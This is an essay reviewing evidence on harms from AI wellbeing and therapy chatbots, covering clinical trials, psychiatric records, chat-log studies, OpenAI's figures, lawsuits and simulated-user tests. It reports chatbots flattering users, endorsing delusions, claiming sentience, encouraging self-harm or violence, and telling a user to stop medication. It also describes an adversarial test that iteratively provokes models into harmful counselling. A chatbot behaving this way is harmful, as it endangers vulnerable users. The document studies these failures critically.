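Some AI wellbeing tools write a guided meditation to suit the user's mood. Others ask questions that prompt reflection, coach people through exercises such as challenging a negative thought, or hold conversations much like therapy. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT will do all of this on request. Most of these tools now run on a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and writes a new reply each time. Nobody can check all of its possible replies in advance, as a teacher can check a recorded meditation.

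Trials have found little serious harm from AI wellbeing tools. This is only weak evidence that the tools are safe, because most of the trials were small and short, and researchers often didn't ask about harm or asked only the people who had used the tool.

### Meditations written by AI

In *MindfulAgents* (2026), Wu, Feng and colleagues describe a system that writes a new meditation for each session. It has three parts, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The first drafts scripts of 5, 10 or 15 minutes, which meditation experts edit and approve. The second chats with the user about how they feel and how earlier sessions went. The third rewrites an approved script to fit the user's mood, chosen technique and recent conversations. A synthetic voice then reads the result aloud.

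Wu and colleagues call the approved scripts "safety templates", but the user hears a rewritten version that no person has reviewed. Software checks its format, and the system has instructions for spotting signs of a crisis. Two experts rated rewritten scripts for 12 invented users on how well they followed the teaching method, how personal they were and how good they were overall, but did not rate risk separately.

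A psychologist who helped design the system said it shouldn't try to "fix" panic attacks on its own and should be able to hand users over to a person or a crisis service. Yet "panic attack" is one of the goals the system has scripts for. A short meditation might help someone who is panicking, but several patients in the bipolar disorder study panicked because they were focusing on their breathing.

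The team first had 13 people try three versions of the system for about ten minutes each. In the main study, 62 people took two weeks of standard lessons. For the next two weeks they practised as they liked, 29 with the full system and 33 with fixed scripts that matched only their goal. People with the full system did 0.94 sessions a day, compared with 0.40 in the other group, and their mindfulness scores improved more. Changes in mood, anxiety and sleep did not differ significantly between the groups.

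Neither study's measures included a question about adverse experiences. The anxiety questionnaire could have shown how many people got worse, but Wu and colleagues report only the average change. They also left out 24 of the 91 people who started, because those 24 had completed too few lessons. Some may have stopped because meditating felt bad. Even if the team had asked all 29 users about harm and found none, the true rate could have been as high as 10%.

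The system's main success was getting people to meditate more, which could also increase any harm that depends on the amount of practice. But sessions lasted 15 minutes or less, and users averaged under 15 minutes a day, far less than people do on a retreat. The more realistic worry is that someone in distress will hear an unsuitable script while alone.

### One conversation about a personal problem

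The largest trial tested ordinary advice from a general-purpose model. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to different kinds of conversation with GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. Each person had one 20-minute conversation. People in eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and those in the ninth talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

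By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. These are self-reports, but they suggest that many people would try a meditation or writing exercise if a chatbot recommended it.

Right after the conversation, wellbeing was slightly lower in the groups that had discussed a problem than in the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. The paper's abstract describes this as advice temporarily reducing wellbeing. However, according to its discussion section, talking about hobbies made people feel better temporarily, which may explain part of the gap. Discussing a personal problem for twenty minutes could also lower someone's mood a little, whoever they were talking to.

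Luettgau and colleagues also counted the people who got worse, meaning that their score on a two-question depression or anxiety scale rose by at least two points or crossed the threshold for a likely disorder. About 6% to 8% of each group got worse. The hobby group had only about 250 people, so the true difference between it and the other groups could still be around three percentage points in either direction. Since everyone talked to the same AI, the trial can't show whether people would have done better with no chatbot.

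Participants also had protection that ordinary users lack. A second model checked each reply before it was sent, and GPT-4o had to rewrite any that looked harmful. After the trial, the team reviewed the blocked replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people (about 1%) would have seen at least one. Telling GPT-4o to be careful did not reduce the rate of potentially harmful replies. If each conversation carried the same 1% risk, someone who had 50 conversations would have about a 38% chance of seeing at least one such reply. These figures depend on what counts as harmful advice, and the professionals who rated examples to train the filter often disagreed about that.

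### Chatbots that act like therapists

Woebot, a chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, originally used replies that its makers had written in advance. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 trial in which its makers compared this version with one that used a language model. They randomly assigned 160 adults to one version or the other for two weeks, with no follow-up. They looked for adverse events in the conversations and at the study's assessments, and found none that were serious or that they attributed to the product. With 81 people using the language model, finding no cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%.

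The team also read all 2,207 of the model's replies. None broke the rules, which banned medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. But a reply could follow these rules and still upset someone. When one user said only that they were hungover, the model replied that this could mean "having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers called this undesired behaviour but not a failure. All the authors worked for Woebot's maker, so they were judging their own product.

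Therabot, from Dartmouth College, had much freer conversations. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues report on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot while the others were on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), users' symptoms improved significantly. Almost three-quarters of those with access to Therabot were receiving no other treatment.

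Staff stepped in 15 times out of concern for a user's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from Therabot. That is 28 interventions for 106 people, though some may have needed more than one. The 15 safety concerns don't show that Therabot made anyone worse, since people with depression may have suicidal thoughts anyway, and staff had no conversations from people on the waiting list to compare. The 13 corrections are clearer evidence of a problem with the chatbot, though nobody knows what would have happened without them.

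The trial therefore tested Therabot together with the staff who supervised it. Michael Heinz, who led the study, told Digital Health Insights that no such system is "ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". A company that released the same chatbot without supervision could not rely on the trial's safety results.

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), a smaller pilot with this kind of supervision, reported that 8% of users triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and saw no need to contact any of these users. The study had no comparison group.

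In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT with no treatment in a three-week trial of 147 people. Compared with no treatment, both chatbots reduced depression on one of the two scales, and neither clearly reduced anxiety. The paper says no adverse events were reported, but the trial measured only depression, anxiety, wellbeing and attitudes to AI, and the paper doesn't describe asking anyone about adverse events. Only 39% of the therapy chatbot group completed all their sessions, and this group had the highest dropout, which could include people who left because they found the chatbot upsetting.

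### When researchers asked about specific harms

Two Swedish trials used the Negative Effects Questionnaire, on which participants report whether each of 20 problems occurred and whether treatment caused it. In *Anna vs. Judith* (2026), Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues randomly assigned 102 adults with social anxiety to an AI version of cognitive behavioural therapy, an AI version of psychodynamic therapy, or a waiting list. Both AI therapies ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for four weeks. Neither had reduced social anxiety significantly more than the waiting list by the end of treatment, though a month later the psychodynamic version was doing better than the waiting list.

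Of the 68 people who had AI therapy, 45 answered the questionnaire. Of those, 76% reported at least one negative effect, and 69% (31 people) blamed the treatment for at least one. The most common effect was the return of unpleasant memories, which 51% reported. Among all 68, the share who blamed the treatment for a negative effect could be anywhere from 46% to 79%, depending on the 23 who didn't answer.

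Rates like these are common in treatments without AI. In *Evaluation of an Online-Based Self-Help Program for Patients With Panic Disorder*, 46% of the treated group said that unpleasant memories had resurfaced. The control group's answers on the same questionnaire did not differ significantly overall from the treated group's. So some of the negative effects in the Swedish trial would probably have happened anyway, but *Anna vs. Judith* does not report the waiting list's answers, which would help show how many.

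Some participants did complain about the AI itself, saying that it forgot what they had told it or repeated exercises. One wanted limits on daily use because it became overwhelming that the chatbot kept responding no matter what. The chatbot allowed up to 75 messages a day, whereas a human therapist ends the session after about an hour.

The second trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (2026), by Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, asked the same questions of people helped by AI and people helped by humans. It enrolled 263 adults, most of whom took a nine-week online course. Some got written feedback from a human therapist. Others got feedback drafted by a language model and read by a psychologist, who never changed a message. The researchers deliberately misinformed some participants about which kind they were getting.

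People with AI feedback reported an average of 4.4 negative effects, compared with 3.7 for those with human feedback. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.6 fewer to 2.0 more with AI. The abstract describes AI feedback as producing similar improvement "without greater harm", but this result can't rule out a moderate increase in negative effects. Only 93 of the 176 people who were due to get feedback answered the questionnaire, and the team had stopped recruiting well short of its target of 480.

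In the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, 11 people, or 9.8% of those who answered, reported suicidal thoughts, even though the trial had excluded anyone at significant risk of suicide. The researchers recorded no serious adverse events that they attributed to treatment. They give one figure for suicidal thoughts across all the treated groups, so readers can't tell whether AI feedback affected the rate.

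### Companions and everyday chatbots

Researchers have looked mainly for loneliness and dependence in people who use chatbots for company. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but tended to lead to less emotional dependence on the chatbot.

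People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The chatbot may not have caused this, because participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have more time and more reason to talk to a machine. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include such a group. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), they randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This is good evidence that companions don't usually harm people within three weeks, but people who volunteer to chat for a study may respond differently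 from those who seek out a companion because they are lonely.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) asked people whether AI had worsened their mental health or their relationships. It compared people who actively used AI for social and emotional purposes with people who used it as they usually did. Scores for withdrawal-like feelings rose by 18% in the active group, while scores for failing to cut down rose by 18% in the other group. Since each group got worse on a different question, these results don't show that active use causes dependence.

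### Missing comparisons

In the best meditation trials, such as those of short recordings and of veterans with chronic pain, researchers ask all participants, including those who don't meditate, the same specific questions about harm. Most trials of AI tools lack either such questions or a group without AI that answers them.

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | How researchers looked for harm |
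|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One conversation, then 2 to 3 weeks | Talking to the same AI about hobbies | Worsening on two short symptom scales |
| Campellone and colleagues | 160 | 2 weeks | Woebot with prewritten replies | Adverse events in conversations and assessments |
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 | 4 weeks of treatment | Waiting list | Staff review of conversations |
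| Kuta and colleagues | 147 | 3 weeks | No treatment | No specific questions described |
| *Anna vs. Judith* | 102 | 4 weeks | Waiting list | 20-item questionnaire, with answers only from treated people |
| AI or human feedback | 263 | 9 weeks | Human feedback | The same questionnaire for both kinds of feedback |
| Wu and colleagues | 62 | 2 weeks with the assigned system | Fixed meditation scripts | No question about adverse experiences |
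| Extended chatbot use | 981 | 4 weeks | Other ways of using a chatbot | Loneliness, dependence and problematic use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | Loneliness and relationships |

As with psychotherapy, an average benefit gives some indirect reassurance about how many people get worse. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies of depression and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. The average benefit in eight studies of anxiety was only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The results therefore give this reassurance only for depression.

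### Who took part, and for how long

The trials excluded many of the people who might be most vulnerable. The Woebot trial excluded people who had a suicide plan or had attempted suicide in the past year. Both Swedish trials excluded people with severe depression or a significant suicide risk, and anyone already in psychological treatment. Kuta and colleagues excluded everyone in psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress. These precautions were sensible, but nobody screens people before they use ChatGPT at home.

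Participants who pass screening can still become suicidal during a trial. *Anna vs. Judith* did not reassess suicide risk during treatment. To protect privacy, it also encrypted the conversations on participants' phones, so staff couldn't read them. It relied on participants to flag inappropriate replies, and nobody flagged any. But a person in crisis may not report a bad reply, and someone whose delusion the chatbot has endorsed may not see the reply as inappropriate.

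The longest of these trials lasted nine weeks and involved feedback about once a week, while some people talk to a chatbot for hours a day over many months. Luettgau and colleagues deliberately studied one short conversation and say their results can't be applied to vulnerable people or long-term use. Dependence could take longer to develop than most of these trials lasted.

Even the largest trial provided almost no evidence about psychosis. At the usual rate of new psychotic disorders, about 0.03 cases would be expected in two and a half weeks among the 2,190 people who completed the personal-advice trial. If the conversation had made psychosis ten times as likely, there would still have been about a 75% chance of seeing no cases.

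The models also change faster than researchers can test them. Kuta and colleagues' participants used GPT-4o in the winter of 2024 to 2025, and the results came out in April 2026. The Woebot trial used a model from before GPT-4. A newer model may be better at detecting distress, but it may also be more persuasive or store more information about the user. In the personal-advice trial, people were somewhat more likely to follow advice when the model had their personal details (77.7%, compared with 73.6%), and that model had much less information about them than a chatbot with months of saved conversations would.

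## What do deployed chatbots and tests of AI models show?

The trials of AI wellbeing tools excluded many of the people most at risk of harm, so evidence about the worst outcomes comes mostly from people who used chatbots on their own. Clinicians have described some of these users in medical notes, and a few users have given researchers their conversations. Other researchers have tested how AI models reply to simulated users who are deluded or suicidal. This work makes it likely that chatbots sometimes strengthen delusions, but nobody knows how often, or how many of the users who became ill would have done so anyway.

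Journalists often call such cases "AI psychosis". According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, the similar term "AI-associated psychosis" describes symptoms that start or worsen while someone is using a chatbot. The term is not an established diagnosis and does not imply that the chatbot caused the symptoms.

### Patient records and clinicians' reports

Aarhus University's *New research* summarises a search of psychiatric records that a Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published in February 2026. The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings in the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They found matches in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers independently read these notes for signs that a chatbot might have contributed to a patient's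 symptoms, and settled disagreements by discussion.

The notes of 38 patients showed signs of possible harm from chatbot use. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The threshold for possible harm was low, so a patient could count because a chatbot featured in their delusion, even if the chatbot had said nothing to encourage the delusion. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

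The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone in the search, but this is not a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health, but only 0.23% of the Danish patients (126 people) had a note that mentioned one. If one patient in ten had used a chatbot, the notes would have recorded about 2% of the users. Staff may also be more likely to note chatbot use when it causes trouble, so 38 out of 126 could overstate the risk to users.

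*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, limited to patients with psychosis. Three raters classified 73 patients and judged that conversations with AI had played a part in the psychosis of 28. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with it. People can therefore have delusions about AI that did not come from talking to a chatbot, just as earlier patients had delusions about radio and television.

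Among the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", the raters most often judged that AI had amplified an existing condition (64.3%). A first psychotic episode was more common in this group (60.7%) than in the other two. This may be because people in early psychosis are easier to influence, but clinicians may also take a fuller history from newly ill patients and so be more likely to learn of chatbot use.

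Most of these cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o, because more than half of the search period fell after its release and chatbots were gaining users quickly.

Clinicians' accounts are more vivid but harder to interpret. In January 2026 The New York Times reported on the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. More than 30 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to the summary *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*. Many also mentioned benefits, such as help in understanding a diagnosis. These numbers don't show how common such experiences are, because clinicians with a striking case had more reason to talk to a reporter.

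*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) retells some of the cases. A psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, some with no history of mental illness. Some of the seven may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt records. In another case, a healthcare professional became convinced after two nights of chatbot use that her dead brother was communicating with her through digital traces. She was also restless and taking medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so the chatbot was not the only possible cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, but not the primary one.

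### How a conversation could strengthen a delusion

The main proposed explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to put agreeing with or flattering its user ahead of accuracy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them.

Suppose someone notices the same number several times in a day and asks a chatbot whether it means something. A friend might have laughed, and the idea would have gone no further, but the chatbot replies that the pattern could well be significant. The user then asks who might be sending the message. The chatbot suggests a sender, because each reply depends on the conversation so far, which now treats the message as real. The user adds details, and the chatbot works them into a theory. When friends object, the user talks to them less and goes back to the chatbot, which takes the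 theory seriously.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes similar conversations. It analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from a support group, and journalists had already written about some of them. After a chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. The user decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot responded with flattery. Another user brought articles and other people's accounts as evidence against the idea that AI was sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

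The team used an AI model to label the messages. In a sample of 560, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%.

The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures probably overstate the flattery, because they include summaries of what the user has just said, which therapists give deliberately. The 37.5% figure is a better guide. Two of the 19 people contributed nearly half of the messages, so we can learn little about a typical user from totals across messages.

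Some replies to people in crisis were dangerous. After the 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. After messages about violence towards others, it encouraged the user in 33.3% of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7%. (One passage gives the encouragement rate as 17%, apparently confusing the two figures.) One of the 19 users died by suicide.

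Moore and colleagues included only people whose logs showed delusions, so the study can't show how often such conversations lead to delusions, or how often other people say something equally odd to a chatbot and then drop the idea.

### Who influences whom?

Even if a chatbot agrees with every delusion, the user may be doing all the work. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this with logs from 19 users in the same project. They built a statistical model that predicts whether each message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it. Every earlier delusional message adds some influence, which then fades at a constant rate:

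influence remaining = initial strength × ½^(turns since the message ÷ half-life)

They measured strength in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. An increase of 1.25 therefore multiplies the odds by e^1.25, or about 3.5.

| Influence of delusional messages | Initial strength | Half-life, in turns of the affected speaker |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
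| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

For a typical participant, one delusional message from the user, at full strength, would raise the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 96%. One from the chatbot would raise the chance that the user's message is delusional from about 5% to 15%. The user's effect on the chatbot is much larger than the reverse, but it is almost gone after three turns, while about 44% of the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones remains. A chatbot that has started to treat a delusion as true tends to keep doing so, which gives the user more delusional messages to respond to.

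A version of the model with no influence from chatbot to user fitted the data much worse. This is the best evidence so far that users respond to what the chatbot says, but it is based only on timing. The user and the chatbot might both become more delusional because the topic has changed, or because the user has stopped sleeping and is getting more manic by the hour. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden causes could distort the model's results. They consider it unethical to run the obvious experiment, which would vary how a chatbot responds to deluded people.

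The labelling is another possible source of error. The AI model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it. If a delusional message made the model more likely to label the next few as delusional, this would look like one speaker influencing the other. Human raters also disagreed with about a third of the model's "delusional" labels on user messages.

### Meditation and spiritual experience

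Spiritual ideas are common in these conversations. One of the 19 users began by asking for career advice, moved on to divinity and romance, and planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another wrote stories about cosmology with a chatbot, developed a new form of mysticism, and came to see the chatbot as one of its beings. A third tried to found a church. A forensic psychiatrist told the Times that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two people facing violent felony charges, both of whom had developed messianic beliefs. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* adds that some users report a "spiritual awakening", which can be profound and destabilising even if nobody regards it as mental illness.

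None of the 19 case summaries starts with meditation, and neither do the individual Times cases that Becker retells. A link is still plausible, because some meditators in the Brown interviews came to believe they were enlightened or had received special knowledge, and a chatbot could affirm such beliefs at any hour. A human teacher can do this too. For example, one told a frightened woman to keep meditating on emptiness, and three days later she went into hospital. Nobody has compared how meditators fare after taking such an experience to a chatbot, a teacher or a friend.

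### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI can count users in distress across all of ChatGPT, which outside researchers can't do. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer reports that, in the same research, an estimated 0.15% expressed suicidal intent and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

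These numbers measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. At the usual rate of 27 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, about 216,000 of 800 million people would develop one each year, or over 4,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. A few hundred published cases could therefore all be coincidences of timing, so evidence that a chatbot contributed has to come from what it said and what happened next.

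The 0.07% figure is also uncertain because, when a detector looks for something rare, many of the users it flags can be false positives even if it is very accurate. If the true share were 0.02% and the detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, OpenAI would still get about 0.07%. The detector could also miss people who express their delusions calmly. OpenAI says such conversations are difficult to detect and measure.

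OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut replies that fell short of the company's own standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. Without the starting rate, outsiders can't work out how many of these replies remained. OpenAI's published test scores don't provide that rate, because they come from deliberately hard cases and, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, do not represent average use.

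A year later, in October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Chakarian (2026) adds in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI had just released its first report on teenagers' use.

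### Lawsuits and complaints

Lawsuits can reveal conversations that companies would otherwise keep private, but a complaint presents only the plaintiff's side. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot service Character.ai, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that the product was addictive and manipulative. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. The suits included allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide.

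One complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission fits the idea that users lose outside correction. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a woman alleged that ChatGPT told her son to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents, and that he had a delusional breakdown.

A chatbot might also do harm without encouraging anything harmful, if people confide in it instead of in someone who could step in. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts, but not her therapist, parents or best friend. She later died. People also hid such thoughts before chatbots existed, so no one can know whether she would otherwise have told anyone.

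### Tests with simulated users

Tests with simulated users avoid some of these problems, because researchers can give several models the same situation without risking anyone's health. Most of these tests use one AI model to judge another's replies.

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, 2026) tested whether AI judges can reliably assess chatbot replies to people with psychosis. They turned 16 published descriptions of patients with psychosis into messages and collected replies from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With advice from psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validates the delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people and three AI judges answered all seven questions for each of the 64 replies.

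The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a kappa of 0.75 against the two people's agreed answers, and the other two judges reached 0.68 and 0.56. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.75 means agreement on 87.5% of answers. A majority vote of the three judges did no better than Gemini alone. Agreement was nearly perfect on whether a reply suggested professional help (0.97) but poor on whether the reply embellished the delusion (0.34), which is the question closest to the feared mechanism. The two people had no clinical training, so these figures do not measure agreement with clinicians.

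The criteria are also open to dispute. Any challenge to the delusion counts against a reply, yet the paper cites clinical guidelines that encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs.

### Distress with and without a delusion

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, tested longer conversations and added a comparison group. From 40 reported cases they created 30 fictional users, whose delusions involved a sentient AI, emotional dependence on AI or a spiritual mission. An AI model played each user for 16 turns. The user began calmly, became distressed and finally expressed thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. The comparison group consisted of matched versions of the same users, who were just as distressed but had no delusions.

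With a basic prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. One small model, OLMo-3-7B, directed the user toward help at least once during the most dangerous stage in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B did so more often when there was a delusion.

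When asked to rate the distress, the weaker models recognised it about equally well in both versions, so they hadn't overlooked it. A run of replies that accepted the user's premises was associated with fewer attempts to direct the user to help in conversations with a delusion, and slightly more in conversations without one. This supports the turn-by-turn account, at least in simulation. Spiritual or messianic delusions produced the most reinforcement of harm.

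Models confirmed delusions less when told to check for them and then draft guidance for themselves, but some models were bad at checking. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns. Telling models to assess the user's distress before replying did not make them confirm delusions less.

### Searching for the worst case

In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tried to make AI models fail as counsellors. Another AI model played a client for up to 10 turns. If the counsellor's replies weren't harmful enough, the system rewrote the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. The eight models tested had overall failure rates from 91.4% to 99.7%. The failures included encouraging dependence and treating normal emotions as illness.

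Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the eight, although it did very well in *Lost in Delusion*. The two results are compatible because repeated attempts make a failure much easier to find. If a model failed 40% of the time and each attempt were independent, five attempts would produce at least one failure 92% of the time. Here, each new attempt also used feedback from the last. A severity score of just 2 out of 5 counted as a failure. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, played the client, revised the attacks and judged the replies, so the search may have found conversations that GPT-4o-mini in particular rates badly. The rates show that safeguards can fail under pressure, but they don't measure how often safeguards fail in ordinary use.

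| Test | Conversation | Models tested | Agreement between AI judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | One message describing psychosis | 4 | Kappa 0.56 to 0.75 |
| Aquilina and colleagues | 16 turns, with and without a delusion | 6 | 0.72 to 0.82 on safety, on a similar scale |
| Lee and colleagues | Up to 10 turns, revised to provoke harm | 8 | Described as strong |

Two of the paper's authors and three graduate students in computer science checked the judge in *Lost in Delusion*. Raters with clinical training checked only that the simulated users expressed the intended distress and delusions. Psychiatric research on deployed products is less reassuring than the best scores in that test. In March 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues reported in JAMA Psychiatry that every version of ChatGPT they tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic prompts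 at an unacceptable rate, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*.

GPT-5.5 is the newest OpenAI model in these three tests, and the company has since released others. Sixteen turns is also far shorter than the conversations that worry clinicians. The longest conversation in the Stanford logs ran to 5,067 messages, and people may gradually develop a delusion over days or weeks. A model that avoids reinforcing a delusion for 16 turns might still reinforce it after several hundred.

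Tests with simulated users measure chatbots' replies, not their effects on people. A real user might ignore a reply that scores badly, or leave after one that scores well. In *Lost in Delusion*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe as GPT-5.5 but dismissed users' emotions more (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2). Raters agreed poorly on that measure, but the difference could matter if a frightened person who feels dismissed looks for a chatbot that will agree with them.

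## What should an AI system do when it suggests an introspective practice?

Most of the evidence on harm from introspective practices comes from people guided by a teacher, a therapist or a recording. A chatbot resembles each in some ways, so some of that evidence applies to chatbots much better than the rest.

### A teacher, a recording and a chatbot

| | Teacher | Recording | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
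| Dose | The course or retreat sets it | Fixed length, though people can replay it | Whatever the user asks for, unless the developer sets a limit |
| Noticing distress | Can see and hear the student | Impossible | Depends on what the user types or says |
| Consent | The student signs up in advance | The user picks a title and presses play | An exercise may begin in the middle of another conversation |
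| Availability | Set times | Any hour, but it ends | Any hour, with no natural end |
| Personalisation | Can change the exercise | None | Can change the exercise, for better or worse |
| Tendency to agree | Varies with the teacher | None | Often strong, but varies with the model |

The most important difference between a human teacher and a chatbot is probably the ability to notice distress. *Progress or Pathology?* (Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) reanalyzed the Brown interviews to find out how meditators and teachers decide that something has gone wrong. One clinician who also taught meditation watched for restlessness, changes in breathing, dissociation and trouble keeping eye contact. A text chatbot can't see any of these signs, and because people don't type while they meditate, it can't tell whether a user is calm, asleep or panicking.

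Teachers miss a lot too. Participants in the chronic pain pilot wrote in their journals about problems they never mentioned in class. A chatbot could catch more of these problems because it can ask every user specific questions in private after every session, which a teacher with a class of thirty can't do.

A frightened or elated meditator may also need someone who will disagree with them. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes chatbots that reassure users endlessly without the pushback a friend or therapist would typically give. Some teachers on the retreats described earlier didn't push back either, while the best models in the simulated conversations rarely confirmed a delusion. So it matters which teacher or model a person has, but a user usually can't tell beforehand which ones will push back.

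An AI system should ask for consent before it begins an introspective exercise, because a conversation can turn into one without the user deciding to start it. Someone who asks a chatbot about an argument with their boss may be describing where in their body they feel the anger three replies later. They haven't had the time to think about it that someone booking a retreat has.

The evidence on short recordings carries over best. If a chatbot plays a fixed ten-minute script, the user hears much the same thing as a participant in a trial, although a user who turned to the chatbot in distress may react differently from a member of the general public. Retreat evidence carries over mainly as a warning. A retreat at home can involve just as many hours and as much silence, with no staff. (It is easier to leave, and people sleep in their own beds, which may offset some of this.)

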